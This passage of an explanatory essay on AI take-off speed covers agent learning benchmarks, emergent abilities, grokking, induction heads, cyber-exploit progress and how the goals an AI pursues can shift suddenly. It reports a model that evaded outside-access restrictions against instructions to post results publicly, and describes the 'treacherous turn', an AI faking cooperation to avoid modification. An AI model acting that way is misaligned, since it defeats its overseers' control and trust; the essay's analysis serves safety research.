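| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

GPT-5.5 was 10.8 points ahead of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, after two hours and 11.0 points ahead after twelve, so nearly all of its lead came from the first two hours, when prior knowledge probably helps most. But GPT-5.5 may also have learned faster in those two hours, and further points are harder to gain when a model's score is already high. Service interruptions, which became more frequent in the second half of GPT-5.4's runs, may have lowered that model's figures.

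A direct way to separate knowledge from learning would be to give an agent the same two hours with all feedback turned off. Any improvement would come from what it already knew and from thinking longer. The additional improvement with feedback turned on would be a much better measure of learning from the environment.

### Experience compared with starting again

An agent's best score could also rise through luck, since more attempts give it more chances to find a good answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks. They compared single 12-hour runs, in which the agent kept its files, results and feedback, with sets of six separate two-hour attempts that each started from nothing. The 12-hour runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best attempts from each set of six averaged 36.1.

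Accumulated experience therefore added 6.9 points, which is good evidence that the agent was learning. Yet on these tasks, an agent that forgot everything every two hours still scored 84 percent as much as one that ran continuously for a day. The experiment doesn't count learning within each two-hour attempt, so it measures only the value of longer retention.

A larger context window also helped. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The model could keep files and notes outside the context in both setups, but these evidently didn't fully replace having the original material in view.

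### Learning from one task to the next

All of these runs return to the same task. A person in a new job also gets better at tasks they haven't done before, because they have something in common with earlier ones. *LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with sequences of simple text games that share a hidden pattern.

In one sequence, the agent has to guess a number between 1 and 1,000 and learns after each guess whether the answer is higher or lower. The best general strategy is to halve the range each time, which takes up to ten guesses. But the answer in every game is one of the same three numbers, so an agent that noticed this could find it in at most three guesses.

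Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash often didn't notice the pattern, and started each game by halving the range again. In another sequence, where the range went up to 10,365, Gemini observed that the previous nine answers had all been between 1,461 and 2,278, but still guessed 5,365. Sometimes explaining the pattern to a model made it play worse, because it broke the rules of the game to apply the pattern. These models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, so the failures may no longer be typical, but they show that discovering a pattern and using it are separate abilities.

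Mittal and colleagues can measure how well an agent gathers useful information separately from how well it uses that information. They have one agent play the first few games, then have another take over with the full record of those games. If the later scores improve when the first agent is replaced, the new agent is better at gathering useful information, and if they improve when the second is replaced, the new one is better at using it.

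Two versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, were then trained with reinforcement learning. One was rewarded for single games and the other for its total over ten related games, so the second could benefit from learning something early and using it later. In number guessing, the untrained model earned a total of 2.2, the version trained on single games earned 3.4, and the version trained on sequences earned 5.8. Only this last version improved as the sequence went on. Most of its advantage over the single-game version came from using the record better, and less came from gathering better information.

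The training also helped a little with unfamiliar games. When the researchers trained the model on three kinds of game and tested it on a fourth, its total reward averaged 14 percent higher than the untrained model's. This is limited evidence of transfer, because the model could have become better at text games in general without becoming better at learning from one game to the next. In number guessing, for example, it still did 9 percent worse in the last game than in the first.

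### Learning unfamiliar games

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. A system's existing skills are a poor guide to this, because with enough training developers can make it very good at almost any particular game. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) turned the idea into a test of 135 small video games. Each shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

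For each level, the score is approximately

(*h*/*a*)²,

where *h* is the number of actions a fairly efficient human player needed and *a* is the number the AI used. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human scores 25 percent, and one that needs five times as many scores 4 percent. Beyond roughly that point, the test stops the attempt. Time spent thinking doesn't count, so this is a measure of sample efficiency and not of learning speed.

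The Foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The figure therefore doesn't show that a typical person can finish every game.

The leading models scored almost nothing in March 2026. By November, several had scores close to 100 percent in ARC Prize's *Results*, though its table doesn't separate the different ways of testing them. Adding that information from ARC Prize's other publications gives a clearer history:

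| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Standard |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider adapter |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Provider adapter |

In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes in its replies and loses the rest of its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argued that this put GPT-5.6 Sol at a disadvantage. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general settings that every customer can use, but not software built for the test. ARC Prize now also reports results with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between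 actions and compresses long histories.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 percent with the adapter and no extra reasoning, compared with 62.7 percent at maximum reasoning effort without the adapter. Keeping its earlier reasoning helped more than any amount of new reasoning, which suggests that retention was the main obstacle. Astra already took very good notes in the standard setup, using a compact shorthand it invented for the positions of objects, the rules and its unfinished plans, but these notes evidently left out something useful.

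The higher score is a reasonable measure of how efficiently the whole agent can learn these games, because people use a model together with its harness and the adapter's features are not specific to the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects to the attention given to that score, and the objection is sound when comparing models. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in the standard setup is the best measure of how much the models improved.

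Software designed for particular games can raise a model's score on those games without helping on others. In spring 2026, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it. The harness supplied a strategy for the first kind of game that was no use in the second. Teams can also build whole systems for the test. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent.

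The lowest early scores may also have exaggerated how badly models learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the original test, completed every level. The copies weren't exact, because some of the puzzles are spatial, but the result suggests that the visual format was a large part of the difficulty. The Foundation had concluded the opposite, because the model that reached 97.1 percent with a harness saw the same grids. Both conclusions could be right if the harness helped the model interpret what it saw.

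The scoring formula also makes the change look more sudden, because a fairly steady improvement in efficiency produces a sharp rise in the score. An AI that completed every level would score 8 percent if it took 3.5 times as many actions as the human player, 31 percent if it took 1.8 times as many, and 100 percent if it took the same number.

By this measure, Astra is more efficient than the median human player. With the adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions on 96 percent of levels and 51.7 percent fewer on average. Once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, or more so. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after AI could solve the games.

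Astra was much more expensive than the human players. Its run cost about $17,300, or roughly $315 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game plus a small bonus for each one they finished. The games also all have fixed rules and a definite goal, which most jobs don't. The results show that an AI can learn some unfamiliar things from less experience than a person needs, but not that it can do so cheaply or in every field.

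The two benchmarks can also give different results. GPT-5.5 learned about eight times as fast as GPT-5-Codex on EdgeBench, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored only 0.43 percent on ARC-AGI-3. A model can be quick to improve a computer program over two hours and still fail to work out a simple game, so no single figure describes its learning speed.

### From learning speed to take-off speed

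EdgeBench's scores allow a rough comparison of inner adaptation with outer training. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4. With two hours per task, the new model scored 7.1 points higher than the old one. GPT-5.4 gained 9.6 points by working for another ten hours, so on these tasks, ten hours of the agent's own learning raised the score more than one new release did.

However, that gain applied only to the task at hand and disappeared when the run ended, while GPT-5.5's advantage lasted. A rising learning speed would therefore lead to a fast take-off only if agents could keep what they learn, apply it to other work and continue improving.

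Researchers could measure retention by letting an agent work for 12 hours, then giving only its notes, or its updated weights, to a fresh copy. The share retained would be

The measure is how much higher a copy scores with the notes than without them, divided by how much higher the score at the end of the run is than the score of a copy without the notes.

If an agent finishes with a score of 40, and a fresh copy starts at 10 without the agent's notes and 25 with them, the copy with notes has retained half of the gain. Repeating the test a month later, after many other tasks, would show how much of the gain remains. Giving the notes to the next model would show whether it can benefit from them too. EdgeBench's comparison with restarts shows that experience helps during a run, but it doesn't test whether the gain lasts after the run or transfers to another model.

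To measure transfer, researchers could run a different experiment in which one group of agents spends a day on one company's software before starting on another company's, while a second group spends that day on something unrelated. If the first group learns the new software faster, some of its experience has carried over. The researchers could then try less similar work, such as a biology problem, to see how quickly the advantage shrinks. LatentGym does this on a small scale, with modest results so far. It would be especially useful to know how much of what an agent learns from ordinary engineering work helps it with AI research.

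The ceiling is the easiest to overlook because learning speed can keep rising while the ceiling stays the same. In the earlier example, with t_mid at 2 hours, an agent needs about 31 hours to reach 54 points, which is 90 percent of its ceiling. If t_mid halved every three months, then after a year an agent would need only about 2 hours. It would be much more useful but would still never score more than 60.

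EdgeBench suggests that new models raise the ceiling. GPT-5.5 was 9.1 points ahead of GPT-5.4 after 12 hours, when both were improving very slowly. If so, the higher ceiling came mostly from outer training. But Zhu and colleagues warn against treating the fitted ceiling as a permanent limit, because an agent that works for much longer may find approaches that weren't available to it before. Their longest runs, at 72 hours, still followed the same kind of curve.

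To test whether an agent can raise its own ceiling, researchers would need runs of weeks or months on tasks without a maximum score, such as speeding up a program or improving a chip design. They would also need to report S_max and t_mid separately for each model. If t_mid fell while S_max stayed the same, agents would be reaching the same results sooner. If S_max kept rising during a run, with no new training by the developers, the agent's own learning would be raising it above the level its training had reached.

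## Do abilities appear suddenly?

The average score over many tasks can rise smoothly while scores on individual tasks jump, as happened on EdgeBench. This matters because people often need to prepare for one particular ability. Researchers sometimes call such a jump a phase transition, an abrupt change in a system's behaviour caused by a small, smooth change in some underlying quantity. For example, a block of ice that is heated slowly will abruptly start to melt. In AI, the underlying quantity could be the amount of training computation, the number of training steps, or how reliably a system performs each step of a long task. The abrupt change could be that the system starts to do arithmetic correctly or break into computer networks.

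Jumps matter for take-off because they shorten the warning time even if the average rate of progress is steady. Suppose test scores for two dangerous abilities both rise from 0 to 80 percent over four years, an average of 20 points a year. Scores for the first are 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent in successive years, and scores for the second are 0, 0, 0 and 80. A government that starts preparing when a score reaches 20 percent has three years before the first ability reaches 80 percent, but no time before the second does.

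### Emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent jumps in ability. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' results would not predict it. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude. The score then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² calculations, in a model with 13 billion parameters. On a broad exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

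A flat curve could also mislead experts about why a model failed. GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even at its largest size. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google later trained a much larger model, PaLM, without the changes GPT-3's developers had suggested, and it beat chance.

Some jumps in ability don't require a new model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, which models did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. A developer could therefore conclude from tests that a model lacks an ability, only for a user to discover a prompt that brings it out shortly after release.

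### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a task has *L* steps, each of which succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of getting the whole task right is

*p*^*L*.

For a task with 50 steps, this gives:

| Success on each step | Average steps right | Whole task right |
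|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 98% | 49 | 36% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model's chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, rises from 95 to 99 percent. The model gets only two more steps right on average, but its chance of getting the whole task right rises almost eightfold. A researcher who gives credit only for a perfect answer sees a jump, while one who counts correct steps sees slow improvement.

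Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers. The jump in ability became a smooth improvement, although the models' outputs were the same. The smaller models had seemed to score zero, but with more test questions, even the smallest scored slightly above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give a model either full marks or none.

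The scoring explanation is convincing for most of the early examples, but Schaeffer and colleagues say they haven't ruled out real jumps. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. They found that models often gave correct answers a higher probability before their scores improved, but they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise.

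A jump caused by scoring can still matter in practice, because people often need the whole task done. An agent that is 95 percent reliable on each step of a 50-step job makes 2.5 mistakes per job on average, so somebody has to follow its work and correct it. At 99 percent it makes one mistake every two jobs, which cuts the correction work fivefold. But the share of jobs it can finish alone rises from about one in thirteen to three in five, and at that point a company might start to leave it unsupervised.

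Retries make the jump less abrupt when a program can check the result. If each attempt has about an 8 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 55 percent chance of at least one success. The jump is therefore most abrupt in work where a failed attempt is expensive or hard to notice.

### Jumps that remain

Some jumps remain under smoother scoring. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found improvements that began at a certain pretraining loss even when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes using continuous measures of what happens inside the network.

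Luck in training may explain part of this. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random starting points to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the networks fell into two groups: those that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and those that hadn't. As the models grew, the proportion that succeeded rose gradually. But anyone who trained only one network at each size, as researchers usually do, could see a sudden jump or a fairly smooth rise, depending on the starting points. The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

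There was also a real threshold at three layers, where very successful networks first appeared, quite suddenly. Most three-layer networks still failed, so an ability can become possible at a size well below the one at which people usually observe it.

The researchers found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They randomised part of it 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, some copies learned to answer in the right format and others scored almost nothing. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

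A leading laboratory can't afford to train its largest model hundreds of times. If the chance that a model acquires some ability rose steadily from 20 to 80 percent over several generations, the laboratory would still see only failures and successes, and the first success might come early or late. Forecasters would do better to estimate that chance than to look for a single size at which the ability must appear.

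### Grokking

Abilities can also appear late in the training of a single network. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around after 96, as hours do on a clock. The network was trained on half of the possible equations and tested on the rest. It got nearly all the training equations right within 1,000 steps, which it could do by memorising them. It did little better than guessing on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to get nearly all of them right. The researchers called this delayed improvement on unseen equations grokking.

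The delay is more remarkable than the speed of the final rise. Someone watching only the training score would have concluded after 1,000 steps that the network had nothing left to learn. The rise itself can take hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than the network needed to memorise the training equations. It looks almost vertical on the usual graph because each mark on the horizontal axis stands for ten times as many steps as the last.

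Grokking is limited evidence about large language models, because it depends on a shortage of data. Power and colleagues found that with more training equations, the network's results on familiar and unfamiliar equations tended to improve together. When data was scarcer, removing just 1 percent of the equations could make the network take 40 to 50 percent longer to solve unfamiliar ones. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced the effect to the overall size of a network's weights. The researchers deliberately produced grokking with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some such jumps, if they know to look for them.

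### The sudden appearance of an inner learner

The nearest observed case of an inner learner suddenly appearing comes from ordinary language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers at many points during training. It measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, since it has more text to learn from by then. Early in training, the advantage was less than 0.15 nats, a unit of prediction error, so the model typically gave the correct token at most about 1.2 times as much probability at the later position. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the advantage rose to 0.4 nats, or about 1.5 times as much probability, and it stayed there for the rest of training. For large models, this rise happened within roughly the first 1 to 2 percent of training.

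During the same period, the models formed induction heads. A head is one of several attention units that work side by side in a layer, and an induction head completes patterns that have occurred earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" and "Durs" appears again, the induction head finds the earlier "Durs" and raises the probability of "leys", the token that followed it. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that labels each token with the one before it, and it uses those labels to find the match. This works even for a name that wasn't in the training data, so it is a simple way of learning from the context.

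The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is strong in small models. One-layer networks can't normally form these heads and never showed the jump until Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough. Removing the heads from small attention-only networks eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. In large models, the researchers could show only that the heads and the improvement appear together. Large models also have other mechanisms for in-context learning, including the "function vector" heads that *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) distinguishes from induction heads.

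A circuit like this can form abruptly because its parts are useless separately. Suppose it has three parts with strengths *a*, *b* and *c*, and works in proportion to the product *abc*. If training reduces the error ½(1 − *abc*)² by gradient descent, the first part grows at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = *bc*(1 − *abc*),

and the other two grow in the same way. When *b* and *c* are tiny, improving *a* hardly helps, so progress is very slow. Starting from strengths of 0.01, the circuit takes about 98 units of time to reach 10 percent of its full effect and only 2 more to reach 90 percent. Halfway through, its effect is less than a thousandth of 1 percent, but each part has already doubled in strength. A researcher who knew which parts to measure would see the jump coming.

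The timing of the real transition is partly predictable too. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that it depends on the batch size, the context length and how often pairs of tokens repeat in the data. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified version of the problem, the time needed for induction heads to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context quadruples the time.

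Induction heads show that smooth outer training can abruptly produce an inner learner, but not that such a learner will be powerful. This one mostly completes patterns, and no take-off followed its appearance.

### In-context learning can fade

An inner learner can also disappear as training continues. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters, followed by an unlabelled third of the same kind as one of them. The network could copy the label from the matching example, which is in-context learning. Because each kind of character had the same label throughout training, the network could also memorise the labels in its weights.

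The researchers swapped the two labels to find out which method the network was using. Early in training, the network gave the swapped label, so it was learning from the context. After many more examples, it gave the original label. It was now using a mixed strategy, remembering which label belonged to the character and then finding that label among the two in the context.

The two strategies use the same heads in the second layer but need the first layer to do different things, so one eventually displaces the other. The mixed strategy wins because it makes slightly fewer errors in the end. In-context learning appears first because it forms faster and uses components that the network is already building for the mixed strategy. When Singh and colleagues used data that only in-context learning could solve, the network got stuck, but it learned quickly when they gave it second-layer weights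 from a network that had learned the mixed strategy.

When the matching example was exactly the same drawing as the third character, in-context learning became as accurate as its rival and did not fade. This also held in a larger network with 12 layers, where fading was much slower even when the drawings differed.

Training probably does more to preserve learning from context in language models, because new documents constantly contain names and facts that aren't in the weights. Still, a developer who tests this ability partway through training could overestimate how well the finished model will learn from context. The choice of training texts may affect both whether an inner learner appears and whether it lasts.

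### Predicting the next jump

If an ability improves before its scores rise, a smoother measure should help predict it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a 2025 experiment that used small models to compare 25 collections of training text. Measures based on the probability of correct answers made results on several benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable from models that used 0.01 percent of the target model's computation. Such measures help a developer choose training data, but choosing the better of two collections is easier than predicting when an ability will appear.

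Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to forecast the scores themselves. They make a test easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, or by letting a stronger model influence its choice of words. A small model that scores nearly zero without help may get a measurable score with a hint. Accuracy rises smoothly with both the size of the hint and the size of the model, approximately as

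σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃),

where *C* is the logarithm of training computation, *H* is the amount of help and σ is an S-shaped curve. A larger hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The researchers fit the curve to small models with different amounts of help, then use it to predict a large model's score with *H* = 0.

In one test, they used this method to forecast a large model's score on school mathematics problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. The large model scored 25.9 percent. The forecast was within 3 points of that, while the standard method's was 13 points too low. Across several model families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard method. The standard method could also predict jumps that did not happen. From two small Qwen models, it forecast a score of almost 100 percent on a mathematics competition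 for a larger model that scored 12 percent. The forecast made with hints was off by 3 points.

Luck in training mattered here too. The average error of the version that used a stronger model was 10.2 points with one training run at each of the original sizes, and fell to 3.3 points with three runs at each size and two additional sizes.

These results are good evidence that some apparent jumps are predictable. They came after the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which said researchers couldn't yet tell whether new methods would make such jumps easier to forecast. But the method needs problems with known, readable solutions and a family of models trained in a similar way, so it is harder to apply to an ability nobody has thought to test, or to a model trained in a new way. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest extending it to agents by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting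 the agent finish, but they haven't tried this.

### Software exploitation in 2026

One of the largest recent jumps was in computer security. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, the model turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits (programs or inputs that use a flaw to make software do something it shouldn't), while Anthropic's previous flagship had managed two. The ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for this task.

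Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90 percent confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

A ninetyfold rise in working exploits is compatible with a lead of 7 months, because an exploit usually works only if many things go right at once. In a task with 50 steps, raising reliability from 90 to 98.5 percent per step also makes complete success about ninety times as likely. This may not be exactly what happened with Firefox, but it shows how a moderate lead on an index can produce an enormous lead in finished work.

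A test by the UK AI Security Institute shows both kinds of progress. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. If all the steps were equally hard and any failure ended the attempt, a success rate of 3 in 10 would require about 96 percent reliability on each step. The simulated network was small and had no active defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

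The evidence of a jump in finding flaws is much weaker. Reports of serious flaws at 21 organisations in May were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to search for flaws, so more spending could explain much of the increase. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that Mythos's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

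Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the practical impact of progress can jump even if progress itself follows a straight line on a graph. On Epoch AI's central estimate, a security team planning by the trend would have expected exploit-writing of this quality in about November 2026, but it arrived in April.

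## Can the outcomes an AI pursues change suddenly?

People can prepare for a new ability more easily if they know what a system is likely to use it for, but the outcomes the system pursues may also change abruptly. A pursued outcome is a result that a system's behaviour reliably brings about across varied starting conditions. Checkmate is a pursued outcome of a good chess program, because the program reaches it from many positions against opponents who try to prevent it. The definition concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the program wants anything.

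Identifying which outcome an AI pursues requires varied tests. If the cheese in a maze is always in the top-left corner and a simulated mouse always runs there, nobody can tell whether the mouse is pursuing the cheese or the corner without moving the cheese.

The outcomes an AI pursues can change suddenly in two main ways. Its preferences (the ranking of outcomes that best predicts its choices) may stay the same while its growing ability makes a different plan worthwhile. Or further training may replace the internal mechanism that produced its old behaviour.

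### Fixed preferences and rising ability

Suppose a system can always get a safe outcome, which it values at 1. It values another outcome at 10, but reaching that one takes 100 steps that must all succeed, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. If the system picks whichever option has the higher expected value, its choice depends on how reliable it is at each step:

| Reliability per step | Chance that the plan succeeds | Expected value of the plan | Choice |
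|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.7% | 0.17 | Safe outcome |
| 97% | 4.8% | 0.48 | Safe outcome |
| 98% | 13.3% | 1.33 | Other outcome |
| 99% | 36.6% | 3.66 | Other outcome |

The system switches at about 97.7 percent reliability per step. It always takes the safe outcome below that level and never above it, even though its reliability rose smoothly and its preferences didn't change. Penalties for failure raise the reliability at which it switches, but the switch is still sudden. If a failed attempt were worth −10 to the system, for example because its operators would shut it down, the plan would need a 55 percent chance of success, or about 99.4 percent reliability per step.

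Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the best-known version of this idea. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* describes a weak AI that cooperates because cooperation serves it best, and that may act friendly so its programmers don't modify it. Once nobody can stop it, it pursues its own values. Unlike a sharp left turn, a treacherous turn doesn't require abilities to spread suddenly to new fields. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objected in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies soon become complicated to maintain.

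Goertzel's objection is about deception, but the example with 100 steps doesn't depend on deception. At 97 percent reliability, the system has no reason to deceive anyone, because the safe outcome is its best choice. Testers could watch it make that choice a thousand times without learning how it ranks the two outcomes. His argument better supports the idea that training might not produce the dangerous ranking in the first place.

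Better planning can also make an existing fault worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that uses one model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. If the scores are biased, better predictions make the agent more competent at reaching the wrong result.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that resembles the first kind of switch. An internal model built to work for very long periods was told to post a benchmark's results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's own rules called for a public submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way around restrictions on outside access, then published the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

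OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this behaviour. Staff noticed it and other problems during limited, monitored use, then paused access and built new tests and safeguards. Greater persistence was enough to change the outcome of an attempt that would otherwise have failed. But the model's preferences may also have changed, because it was trained differently from its predecessors. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so forgetting may explain some of the failures.

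### When training fits two outcomes

Training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong outcome if that outcome earned almost as much reward as the right one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. They called this goal misgeneralization, which happens when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

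Their other agents made similar mistakes. One learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time. Another earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the agent often gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed its reward.

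More varied training helped the CoinRun agent, which did much better when just 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning, to any trained system that has the abilities needed for the intended goal but behaves in a way consistent with a different goal.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why the wrong goal can survive training. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes, and the most a mouse can earn in any maze is 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner earns, on average, at most 0.01 less than the best possible mouse. If training gets only within 0.01 of the best possible result, it may produce a mouse that runs to the corner wherever the cheese is.

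They propose choosing the training mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. A mouse that went to the corner instead of the cheese would then meet more and more mazes with the cheese outside the corner. They proved that an agent close to optimal by this standard can't misgeneralize badly in any maze from the available set. Existing methods only approximate the standard, and agents trained with them still sometimes went to the corner. Developers also need to create situations that expose a wrong goal and reward the right behaviour in them, which is much harder for an agent that runs a business than for one in a maze.

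### How one solution replaces another

These experiments mostly tested agents after training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tracked agents throughout training on a simplified cheese task to see whether an agent switches abruptly from pursuing one outcome to pursuing another.

They began with the theory of an idealised learner that weighs performance against complexity. It favours the solution with the lowest value of

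*nG* + λ ln *n*,

where *n* is the number of episodes it has seen and *G* is the solution's regret, meaning how far its average reward falls short of the best possible. The complexity λ, called the local learning coefficient, is lower when many nearby settings of the weights perform almost equally well. Because *n* grows faster than its logarithm, performance eventually matters more than simplicity.

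Suppose a simple solution has a complexity of 100 and a regret of 0.1, while a better one has a complexity of 300 and no regret. They tie when *n*/ln *n* = 200/0.1 = 2,000, at about 19,800 episodes. The formula favours the simple solution by about 50 million to one with 1 percent fewer episodes, and the better solution by a similar margin with 1 percent more. A steady increase in experience can therefore cause a sudden switch from one solution to the other.

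Real training adjusts one set of weights step by step, and nobody has established exactly how this relates to the idealised learner. Elliott and colleagues therefore used the theory only to predict that regret would fall in sudden drops and that complexity would rise at the same time. They tested this with a simulated mouse on an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. In the main version, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training typically went through three stages:

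| Stage | What the mouse does | Average complexity in 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese, wherever it is | 329 |

The mouse's behaviour stayed fairly stable within each stage and changed quickly between them. If training had ended in the second stage, the mouse would have looked competent whenever it started below and to the right of the cheese, but would have run to the corner from other starting points. The mouse skipped the second stage under some training settings, so a developer can't count on seeing an intermediate stage.

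In this experiment, the last switch was an improvement. With more training, the AI went from pursuing the corner to pursuing the cheese, because the training episodes rewarded reaching the cheese over reaching the corner. The theory doesn't imply that the outcomes an AI pursues later in training are always better, because the reward may be wrong.

### Looking inside the agent

Behaviour alone may not reveal which solution is developing. *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, May 2026) examined the same kind of agent with a measure called susceptibility. It estimates how much the complexity of one part of the network would change if a particular starting position became slightly more common in training.

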